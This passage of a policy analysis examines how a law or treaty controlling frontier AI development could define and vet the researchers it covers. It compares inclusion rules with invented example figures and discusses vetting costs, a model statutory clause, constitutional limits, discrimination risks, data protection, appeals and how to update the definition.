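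The choice also affects how easily people can avoid the rule. An engineer can't undo three years of work on pretraining, but she can give up her cluster account and ask a colleague to submit her jobs. She would then fall outside a rule that requires both experience and compute access, but a rule that requires only one of them would still cover her.

### A worked example

Suppose that 3,000 people could do the work a regime wants to control. All the figures in this example are invented except the 70,000 people covered by the publication criterion. That figure is Scher and colleagues' estimate of attendance at top AI conferences, although many people who attend have published nothing.

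| Rule | People covered | Target group covered | Recall | Precision | Target group missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 70,000 | 1,500 | 50% | 2% | 1,500 |
| Employer | 15,000 | 2,400 | 80% | 16% | 600 |
| Frontier experience | 5,000 | 2,400 | 80% | 48% | 600 |
| Compute access | 30,000 | 2,700 | 90% | 9% | 300 |
| Experience or compute access | 31,500 | 2,900 | 97% | 9% | 100 |
| Experience and current compute access | 3,500 | 2,200 | 73% | 63% | 800 |

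The "or" row is calculated from the rows around it. Adding 5,000 and 30,000 counts twice the 3,500 people who meet both criteria, so subtracting them once gives 31,500 people covered by the rule. The same calculation gives 2,900 members of the target group. The example leaves out official designation, because the size and accuracy of such a list depend entirely on the officials who compile it.

The employer and experience rules have the same recall, but the employer rule covers 12,600 people outside the target group and the experience rule only 2,600. Requiring current compute access as well as experience halves that to 1,300, but misses 200 members of the target group who have trained frontier models and no longer have access to many chips. Some may have resigned, lost their jobs or joined a small company, and a secret project would probably find them easier to recruit than people with good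 jobs and large clusters. Excluding them makes sense if the regime is meant to prevent misuse of legal clusters, but not if it is meant to find secret ones.

The narrowest rule misses 800 people, of whom 200 have frontier experience but no compute, 500 have compute but no frontier experience, and 100 have neither. The DeepSeek-V3 paper credited 148 people in research and engineering, so 800 people could staff five teams of that size. The "experience or compute access" rule misses only 100 people, but it covers 28,600 harmless people. Every other rule in the table misses enough people for at least two teams.

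Officials could recover some of the 800 by adding names. Suppose the law lets them list 500 people who do not meet the written test, and 200 of those people belong to the target group. The rule then covers 4,000 people, including 2,400 of the target group, for a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent. This matches the recall of the experience rule while covering 1,000 fewer people, provided that two in five of the people officials add belong to the target group.

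### How many misses each purpose can bear

To stop banned research, a regime has to keep the people it misses from forming a team. Scher guesses that 1 to 10 per cent of frontier research effort would survive a ban. If the same share of the 800 people missed carried on, there would be 8 to 80 of them, too few for a team of 148. But a government could use money or orders to recruit for a secret project, and it would need fewer than one in five of the 800.

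A rule used to verify a treaty can miss more people, because one witness can expose a whole project. Suppose a secret project employs 150 members of the target group and the rule covers 73 per cent of them, or about 110. Inspectors interview a tenth of all covered people each year, and one project member in ten reveals something when questioned. Each covered member has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the project in a given year, and together they have a 67 per cent chance. This calculation fails if the project hires only people the rule does not cover. Anyone who has read a published rule can work out who those people are, so inspectors should also interview some people outside the rule.

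A rule meant to prevent leaks can miss almost no one, but computer permissions already identify nearly everyone who can copy a model's weights. A government that wants to keep know-how at home can tolerate losing some specialists in one part of the work, but not the few people who could direct an entire project. Officials might do better to name those people individually than to rely on any of the rules in the table.

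### When the target group doubles

AI agents are making it possible for more people to do this work. Suppose 3,000 more people become able to do it, bringing the target group to 6,000. None of the 3,000 has frontier experience, but 1,000 attend the conferences, 300 work for a listed employer and 1,800 have access to large amounts of compute. Each list stays the same size because the rules already covered these people, who used to count as harmless.

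| Rule | Target group covered | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 2,500 | 50% | 42% | 2% | 4% |
| Employer | 2,700 | 80% | 45% | 16% | 18% |
| Frontier experience | 2,400 | 80% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| Compute access | 4,500 | 90% | 75% | 9% | 15% |
| Experience or compute access | 4,700 | 97% | 78% | 9% | 15% |
| Experience and current compute access | 2,200 | 73% | 37% | 63% | 63% |

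The narrowest rule now misses 3,800 people instead of 800. If 1 to 10 per cent of them carried on after a ban, that would be 38 to 380 people, and 380 is more than two teams of 148. The chance of exposing a secret project of 150 people through interviews would fall from 67 to 42 per cent, because the rule would cover only about 55 of them.

The rule's precision is still 63 per cent, so an auditor who checked only the people on the list would not notice the change. Compute access is the most reliable criterion here because the newcomers need chips even if agents do most of the research.

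### What vetting would cost

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the US government's background investigations and charges other agencies for them. DCSA (2025) announced prices for the year starting October 2026, subject to final approval. The simplest investigation costs $197, the level normally used for a Secret clearance costs $455, and the level for Top Secret costs $5,890. Continuous vetting, the ongoing automated checks of a person's records after the investigation, costs $83.40 a year.

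At the price of a Top Secret investigation, the narrowest rule would cost $20.6 million for 3,500 people, and the publications rule would cost $412 million for 70,000. That is about $9,400 for each member of the target group covered by the narrowest rule and $275,000 for each one covered by the publications rule. The $20.6 million is still less than the price of 760 H100s, the number at which the new American rule on remote access begins to apply.

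The actual cost would be somewhat higher. The Pentagon pays another $350 per Top Secret case for adjudication, in which officials decide whether to trust the person. Checks abroad add $990, a charge that would be common because many AI researchers have lived in other countries.

Delay would probably cost more than the fees. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that employees of private contractors now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, 117 of them for adjudication. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of nine to twelve months for intelligence agency jobs, some of which require a lie-detector test.

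Suppose a fifth of the 3,500 people start a covered job each year and cannot work until their clearance arrives. Those 700 people would together lose about 466 years of work. If each earns $300,000 a year, their idle time would cost $140 million a year, compared with about $4 million in investigation fees.

Published waiting times can also be misleading. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, and that much of what the government reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Agencies have since changed their method. Until recently the government also averaged only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, but the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, now includes all of them in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, high-risk investigations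 averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent of cases and 82 days for all cases, against a target of 45. These figures imply that the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days. Researchers with relatives and past jobs in several countries may well fall into that tenth.

The investigation stage has become faster. Three quarters earlier, it averaged 157 days by the old method. AI may speed it up further. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted a DCSA official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. The 243-day average dates from about the same time, so most applicants had not yet seen such a gain.

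The size of the covered group determines whether the system could absorb it. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job board's blog, reports 142,000 high-risk investigations, apparently for one year. The narrowest rule would add about 2.5 per cent to that number, and the publications rule would add nearly 50 per cent. About 121,000 cases of all kinds were already pending in the third quarter.

Employers can often let people start before the full investigation ends, through a preliminary determination based on fingerprints, a clean form and quick record checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* reports that this took about 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones. It estimates that about 80 per cent of workers do not have to wait for the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied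 data in the previous quarter. If the 700 people in the example waited 24 days rather than 243, they would lose 46 years of work between them instead of 466.

Preliminary access carries a risk that someone will fail the full check after getting in. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, describes an audit of the agency that screens American airport workers. The agency had failed to enforce its own rules at about 20 airports, and some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices. At an AI company, a few hours would be enough to copy a model. Preliminary access therefore suits people who run training jobs better than people who can move the weights.

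A licence that stays with the person would also reduce delays. When someone already vetted moves within the Pentagon, officials take about two days to accept the earlier decision. AI researchers change employers often, so the rule on transfers might matter more to them than the speed of a first investigation.

### Three tiers of duties

Because no single list in the example suits both light and heavy duties, a drafter could use three nested lists and attach heavier duties to the smaller ones.

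| Tier | Who is in it | People | Target group, out of 3,000 | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Anyone with frontier experience or large compute access | 31,500 | 2,900 | Complete a form, report changes of job, receive guidance |
| Vetting | Anyone with frontier experience | 5,000 | 2,400 | Pass a basic check before gaining new access, then accept continuous vetting |
| Licensing | Anyone with frontier experience and current access to large compute | 3,500 | 2,200 | Pass a full investigation and get permission to work |

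An engineer who leaves a frontier company and loses her access to compute would move from licensing to vetting, and officials would still know where she works. Vetting would cover the 200 people whom the narrowest rule dropped. Another 500, who have compute but no frontier experience, would appear only on the register, and officials would have no record of the remaining 100. These 800 members of the target group would still need no licence.

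At the prices above, it would cost about $21.7 million to give the 3,500 a Top Secret-level investigation, the other 1,500 people in the vetting tier a $455 check, and all 5,000 a year of continuous vetting. A full investigation of everyone on the register would cost about $186 million. If each person took an hour to fill in the form, the total would be about 16 years of one person's working time.

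Continuous vetting requires people to investigate what the computers flag. Pending DCSA cases that arose from such alerts tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complained to the agency that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project and that they have no reliable date for an answer. Extending continuous vetting from the 5,000 to the whole register would produce about six times as many alerts.

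The basic check also needs records to compare names with. Mitch and colleagues describe a former American programme that compared chemical-plant staff with a terrorism watchlist and identified at least ten people with suspected links. They propose that AI companies submit names for a similar check that returns a pass or fail for each category of concern. They warn that incomplete or outdated records can wrongly flag harmless people and that these databases may miss risks such as negligence or money troubles. Government files may show a tie to a foreign intelligence service, but no watchlist identifies people who would join a banned AI project out of conviction.

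The draft agreement already grades data centres in a similar way, with different checks according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement less viable if countries thought it unfair. With people, the complaints of unfairness would come from engineers who do similar work under different duties, such as two pretraining specialists when only one has a large compute quota that month. A short grace period before anyone changes tier would prevent some of these cases.

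A more serious objection is that governments tend to find new uses for broad lists. Officials could use this register to recruit people for a state AI project or to decide whose visas to renew. A law could limit its use, but a later legislature could change that law once the names had been collected.

Coverage can grow without bad faith, as it has in American continuous vetting. The government focused first on people in national security jobs, then began enrolling staff in other positions of public trust in fiscal 2024. It plans to offer the service for low-risk jobs by September 2027 and to enrol its full workforce by September 2028. Each step has an administrative reason, since a single system is simpler and replaces the old periodic investigations. An AI register could grow from 31,500 people to all 70,000 conference attendees in the same way.

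Of the 31,500 people on the register, 26,500 have compute but no frontier experience. Only 500 of those, or about one in 53, belong to the target group. A drafter could leave their names with the cloud providers and employers, and let officials request the names of people connected with a particular cluster. The companies could pass on the guidance about what the law forbids. The government's own register would then hold 5,000 people.

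This arrangement would be harder to defend if the target group doubled, as in the earlier example. Then 2,300 of the 26,500 would belong to it, about one in 12, and officials would have a stronger reason to want their names in advance. Also, if companies keep the records, an organisation running a secret project on its own chips would hold the only list of the people working on it.

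## Writing, applying and updating the definition

A legislature that adopted the three tiers would have to describe them in words that an engineer, an inspector and a judge would read the same way. The vetting tier needs the most careful wording, because the licensing tier is the same group with current access to compute added. A model clause might read:

> (1) This Part is meant to make it harder to assemble a team that could train a prohibited AI model. No one may use this purpose to extend the Part to a person it does not describe. (2) Anyone who made a substantive contribution to training a frontier model during the look-back period must pass vetting. Anyone who does adjacent work must register. (3) A person made a substantive contribution if, for the equivalent of three months' full-time work, they designed, built or ran the model's training data, pretraining, training software or post-training,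 personally or by giving technical direction to other people or to AI systems. Labelling data, replacing hardware, testing a finished model and giving administrative or legal support do not count. (4) A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose developer used, or planned to use, more FLOP to train it than the figure in the Schedule on the day training began. (5) Adjacent work is technical work on a training run that the developer must declare to inspectors. (6) The look-back period is the past five years. During a halt on frontier training, it runs from five years before the halt began to the present. (7) No one commits an offence under this Part unless they knew the facts that brought them under it or had received written notice.

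The Schedule would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement.

### Testing the key words

"Substantive" comes from American research-security law, which requires scientists seeking federal grants to disclose foreign ties. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, defines a "covered individual" as someone who contributes "in a substantive, meaningful way" to a project's scientific development or execution and whom the funding agency has designated. It does not explain what makes a contribution substantive. The University of Washington's *Covered Individual (Research Security)* states that the definition varies by agency. The designation requirement limits the harm from this vagueness, because a scientist can ask the agency whether it has designated her role.

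Medical research offers more precise wording. A US National Institutes of Health procedure (NIH, 2015) excludes people who only do isolated tasks incidental to a study, such as scheduling patient tests. ITHS, a medical research institute in Seattle, follows another NIH rule that requires a contribution to be both substantive and measurable. That rule includes unpaid people and can include someone with only a bachelor's degree. The model clause takes its excluded tasks from the first rule and its minimum amount of work from the second.

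Under the clause, an engineer who gave a fifth of her time to a pretraining run for a year did 2.4 months of work and is not covered. She would be covered after fifteen months, when her total reached three months. The cut-off is arbitrary, but she can use her own calendar to check whether she meets it. It also leaves out a researcher who spent two weeks fixing a fault that had stopped the whole run, although a secret project might want that researcher more than anyone else on the team.

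California's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, shows what happens without such a measure. It protects a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk, and defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, finds that this could include a large share of a company's staff, since anyone in information security helps prevent the theft of a model, or only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow". An employee who misjudges whether SB 53 covers her may lose her protection against retaliation, and an engineer who made the same mistake about a control regime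 could face prosecution.

SB 53 also omits contractors, although LawAI points out that AI companies often hire them to test models for safety. The model clause refers to "a person", so it covers contractors who do the listed work.

Which developers count as "frontier" depends on the compute threshold in the Schedule. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and as of 26 January 2026 LawAI knew of only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, that had publicly passed it. A personnel rule with that threshold would have missed all of DeepSeek's staff. A threshold of 10²⁴ would include them but cause more disputes about what counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for deciding which activities count towards a threshold. For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²³ to generate training data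 with an older one, the model passes 10²⁴ only if both count. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total but does not mention generated data. The Schedule should therefore list which activities count.

For "general-purpose", a drafter can borrow SB 53's description of a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Scher and colleagues took their definition of AI from a US Senate bill and concede that it may be too broad, since it should not apply to spellcheckers.

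"Adjacent" is the hardest of the three words to define, and the model clause avoids most of the difficulty because it does not refer to fields of study. Since developers must declare these runs, adjacent workers are people who work on a known list of projects. Under the draft agreement, such runs may use only approved techniques, so a team that wants to try a new one has to ask first. Relying on declared runs makes coverage clear, but it leaves out a researcher developing a new approach to AI on a few ordinary computers.

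### Fair notice

American courts can strike down a law for being too vague. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* explains that a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits, and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court considers arbitrary enforcement the more important concern. A government could not avoid the doctrine just by calling its penalties civil. In a 2018 deportation case, according to the Federalist Society's summary, four justices refused to apply a weaker test, largely because deportation is so severe. Losing the right to work in one's profession is also severe, though no court has ruled on a regime like this one.

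Two other Supreme Court decisions suggest how to make the clause safer. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court tolerated more vagueness in business regulation, especially where a law punishes only people who act knowingly and lets them ask officials what it means. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups "training" and "expert advice", partly because Congress had added narrowing definitions and a knowledge requirement. The last paragraph of the model clause includes the same requirement.

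An American court would be much less likely to uphold a criterion such as "researchers in areas adjacent to AI", and it would have nothing to interpret if the criteria were unpublished, as China's are for travel approvals.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a LawAI article about rules whose wording stops serving their aims, recommends stating the aim in the law so that judges can use it to interpret doubtful words. SB 53 goes further and tells courts to construe the whole act liberally. That instruction helps employees when the law protects them, but in a law that restricts people it would let officials stretch the definition whenever they thought someone dangerous. The model clause therefore allows the purpose paragraph to narrow the definition but not to widen it.

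### Speech and teaching

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it to the State Department. The department treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and in practice publishing it counted as exporting it. Bernstein sued in the federal district court for Northern California, alleging that he was not free to teach, publish or discuss his theories with other scientists. The department did not explain that its rules left his academic paper unrestricted until June 1995, after he had sued, according to a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's later opinion.

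The trial court held that source code is speech, and then, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it is published. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* explains that courts presume such restraints invalid and allow them only in very narrow circumstances. The government appealed and lost by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). According to the Internet Library, the dissenting judge argued that source code is mostly a working tool for computers.

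The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could rehear the case. The decision is therefore a warning to drafters, not binding precedent. Another federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website.

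*Humanitarian Law Project* offers some support for restricting what experts teach. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two banned groups how to use international law peacefully, and the Court held that Congress could forbid it. But Congress had banned help to named organisations and left people free to speak independently. The draft agreement's ban on "teaching" and "publishing" prohibited research has no such limit, so it would apply to a lecture to any audience. An American version would have a better chance in court if it restricted private technical help to a banned project and left lectures and papers alone. That would weaken the treaty, because secret projects can also use published methods.

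The model clause does not directly restrict speech. A covered engineer may still lecture, and lecturing does not bring anyone under the definition. But letting officials refuse her a licence because they disliked what she had published would raise the same problem as Bernstein's case.

### National origin and the China Initiative

The clause does not mention nationality. American employers may not discriminate by national origin, and a separate law forbids most of them to prefer citizens over permanent residents and refugees when hiring. Both laws make exceptions for requirements that the government imposes. A company would be fairly safe applying the clause as written, but not if it added checks for its Chinese-born staff. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department complaint that it had demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizens while trying to follow export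 rules.

A neutrally worded rule can still be enforced unevenly. In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, an investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, identified 77 cases. The department had never defined what made a case part of the initiative. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted by then. The focus had shifted from spying towards scientists' failure to fully disclose foreign affiliations on forms.

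The best-known of these defendants was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology arrested in January 2021 over a grant application to the Energy Department. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after energy officials said he had not been required to disclose the affiliations in question. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022.

Far more researchers changed their behaviour than were ever charged. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group distributed the survey, so worried scientists may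 have been more likely to answer.

Evidence that does not depend on who answered a survey supports the same conclusion. Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions (2024) found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. Chinese recruitment and the pandemic may explain part of the rise. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 life scientists around the time of related NIH investigations. Those who had collaborated with scientists in China became less productive than those who had collaborated with scientists elsewhere, especially when the researchers took citations into account.

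An AI regime with lighter duties might frighten fewer people than the initiative, which applied criminal law. But it would cover people who had done nothing wrong, and many of the best experts among them would be from China. If the regime drove them abroad, more skilled people would be outside its control. The agency running it should publish, each year, how many people of each nationality it has sent notices to, refused and investigated. If two engineers had the same role on the same training run and only the Chinese one received a notice, she could use these figures to show that it was part of a pattern.

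### Data protection in Europe

A European register would have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. It limits personal data to stated purposes, requires officials or companies to delete data they no longer need, and gives people a right to correct errors. A look-back period is therefore close to legally necessary. The regulation also gives special protection to data that reveals ethnic origin or political opinions. A file recording an engineer's calls to relatives in Shanghai may reveal ethnic origin, and a check for people who would join a banned project out of conviction would reveal political opinions.

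Governments can claim exceptions for national security, but these are weaker if the state leaves the records with companies. A drafter might do this with the names of people who have compute but no frontier experience. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an order making companies hand over data falls within EU law even if its purpose is national security.

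The regulation also restricts decisions made solely by computers. In 2023 the same court held that a German credit agency's scores counted as such decisions when lenders relied heavily on them. An agency that used language models to score CVs and sent notices to everyone above a certain score would probably need a person to examine each file.

### From notice to appeal

A separate registrar should decide who is covered, since employers want to keep staff off the list and intelligence agencies want to add names. Before notifying someone that they are covered, the registrar should need two records from different sources, such as an employer's project file and a cloud provider's log. The notice should name the model, tasks and dates involved, and give the person thirty days to reply before any duty begins. A person planning to join a secret project could use the thirty days to leave the country,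 so a judge could order temporary restrictions in urgent cases.

Anyone unsure whether the definition covers them should be able to ask for a ruling before taking a job. South Korea's trade ministry must answer similar questions about technologies within 15 days, and the draft agreement's Research Controls division would answer questions about research. A favourable ruling should bind the registrar as long as the person described the work honestly. If the registrar published the rulings without names, other engineers could learn from them.

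Without a proper appeal process, people on past security lists struggled for years to contest their inclusion. In 2001 the United Nations listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and European governments froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the freeze in 2008 because no one had told him the reasons or heard his side. The UN then created an ombudsperson to review such listings, and the UN removed him from its list in 2012. American travellers on the No Fly List could not confirm that they were on it until a federal judge ruled the complaints process inadequate in 2014.

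An appeal body for an AI register would cost little by comparison. If the registrar sent 5,000 notices and 5 per cent were wrong, 250 people would have grounds to appeal. At eight hours per case, hearing them all would take one official about a working year. Some evidence will be secret, but a lawyer with a security clearance could see it on the person's behalf.

Employers could not easily do this work themselves, because they face disclosure duties under California's consumer-reporting law and, as Just Security notes, differing state rules on privacy and automated decisions. Just Security suggests that Congress override only the procedural parts of these laws, and only for defined sensitive roles. Congress would then need a list of those roles. The grades of access described earlier would suit that list better than the model clause, which includes people who have left their jobs.

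### Exemptions

The regime should exempt some people entirely and, for those it covers, exempt some activities. Someone who has only taught machine learning, tested finished models or built narrow tools such as medical scanners does not meet the test of substantive contribution. A covered engineer who takes up teaching or medical imaging stays covered, because she still knows how to train a frontier model, but she should not need a licence for the new work.

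Safety research is difficult to exempt because it often uses the same methods as research into making models more capable. Training models on human judgements of their answers began partly as a safety technique and became a standard step in making chatbots useful. If the law exempted anything called safety research, companies would relabel other work as safety research. A better exemption would cover studying, testing and explaining existing models. A safety project that trained a new model above the declared level would follow the same rules as any other project. The draft agreement would let its technical body authorise larger runs for safety evaluations case by case.

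Researchers will also find restricted results by accident. Scher and colleagues propose that each government set up a secure way to report and contain such discoveries, but their draft does not guarantee that reporting one is safe. The law should state that a prompt report cannot by itself lead to a penalty or bring someone under the regime. Otherwise the people who know most about a dangerous method would have a reason not to report it.

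### Keeping the list accurate

Without a look-back period, a register only grows. If 1,000 people a year qualify and nobody leaves, it will list 20,000 people after twenty years, 15,000 of whom will have done no frontier training for at least five years. With a five-year look-back period, it levels off at 5,000.

The model clause releases nobody during a long halt, so covered people need another way off the list. The American program that paid former Soviet weapons scientists had no clear way out, and in 2007 GAO asked the Energy Department to set criteria for when individuals were ready to graduate from it. An AI regime could let people apply for removal after five years and require the registrar to show why their knowledge still matters. Deletion should extend to copies held by other agencies, or a visa officer may still find a person's name ten years later.

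The whole law should also expire unless the legislature renews it. This would force a debate in which the registrar would have to produce figures on errors, appeals and departures. Expiry dates rarely end a power, however. Congress passed Section 702, an American surveillance law, in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal widened the definition of the companies that must help with surveillance.

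### Who may change the definition

The figure in the Schedule will need changing as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Existing systems give the power to change such figures to very different bodies.

| System | Who can change the definition | How fast | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The California Legislature | As fast as it can pass a bill | A full vote |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for its compute threshold | Months | Parliament or the member states can object |
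| US export rules | The Bureau of Industry and Security | Days, if it skips the usual wait | Public comments afterwards, and the courts |
| Draft agreement | The head of its technical body, in urgent cases | Immediately | Lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves |

Under SB 53, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are also good questions to ask about a definition that covers people. But the department only advises, so a threshold it thinks obsolete remains law until the legislature acts. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission amend its threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and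 hardware.

A definition that is slow to change can become useless. In 1992 Congress regulated digital music recorders with a definition that excluded copies made through a computer's hard drive. MP3 players fell under that exception, and the law was obsolete in less than six years, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*.

A definition can also be updated quickly and still be inaccurate. The same article, in the version on LawAI's site, describes American export controls on supercomputers. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed and raised the threshold six times, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2000. By the late 1990s anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster faster than any limit, and the controls remained badly matched to their purpose for nearly seven years. Officials could change the number quickly,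 but the speed of a single machine had become the wrong thing to measure. If AI agents let people with no training experience do frontier work, the model clause will fail in the same way, and changing the Schedule will not help.

In the draft agreement, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto a change. This protects governments from each other, but affected researchers have no vote or representative on the council.

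A national law could separate rules about training runs from rules about people. The technical body could lower the limit on runs with same-day effect, because a developer can stop a run. It could also remove people from coverage immediately. A change that covered more people would take effect after 90 days unless the legislature rejected it, and would apply only to work begun afterwards. The delay would leave some people uncovered for three months, but the registrar would already know those working on declared runs. Replacing the experience test with another kind of test, such as control over AI agents, would require a new law.
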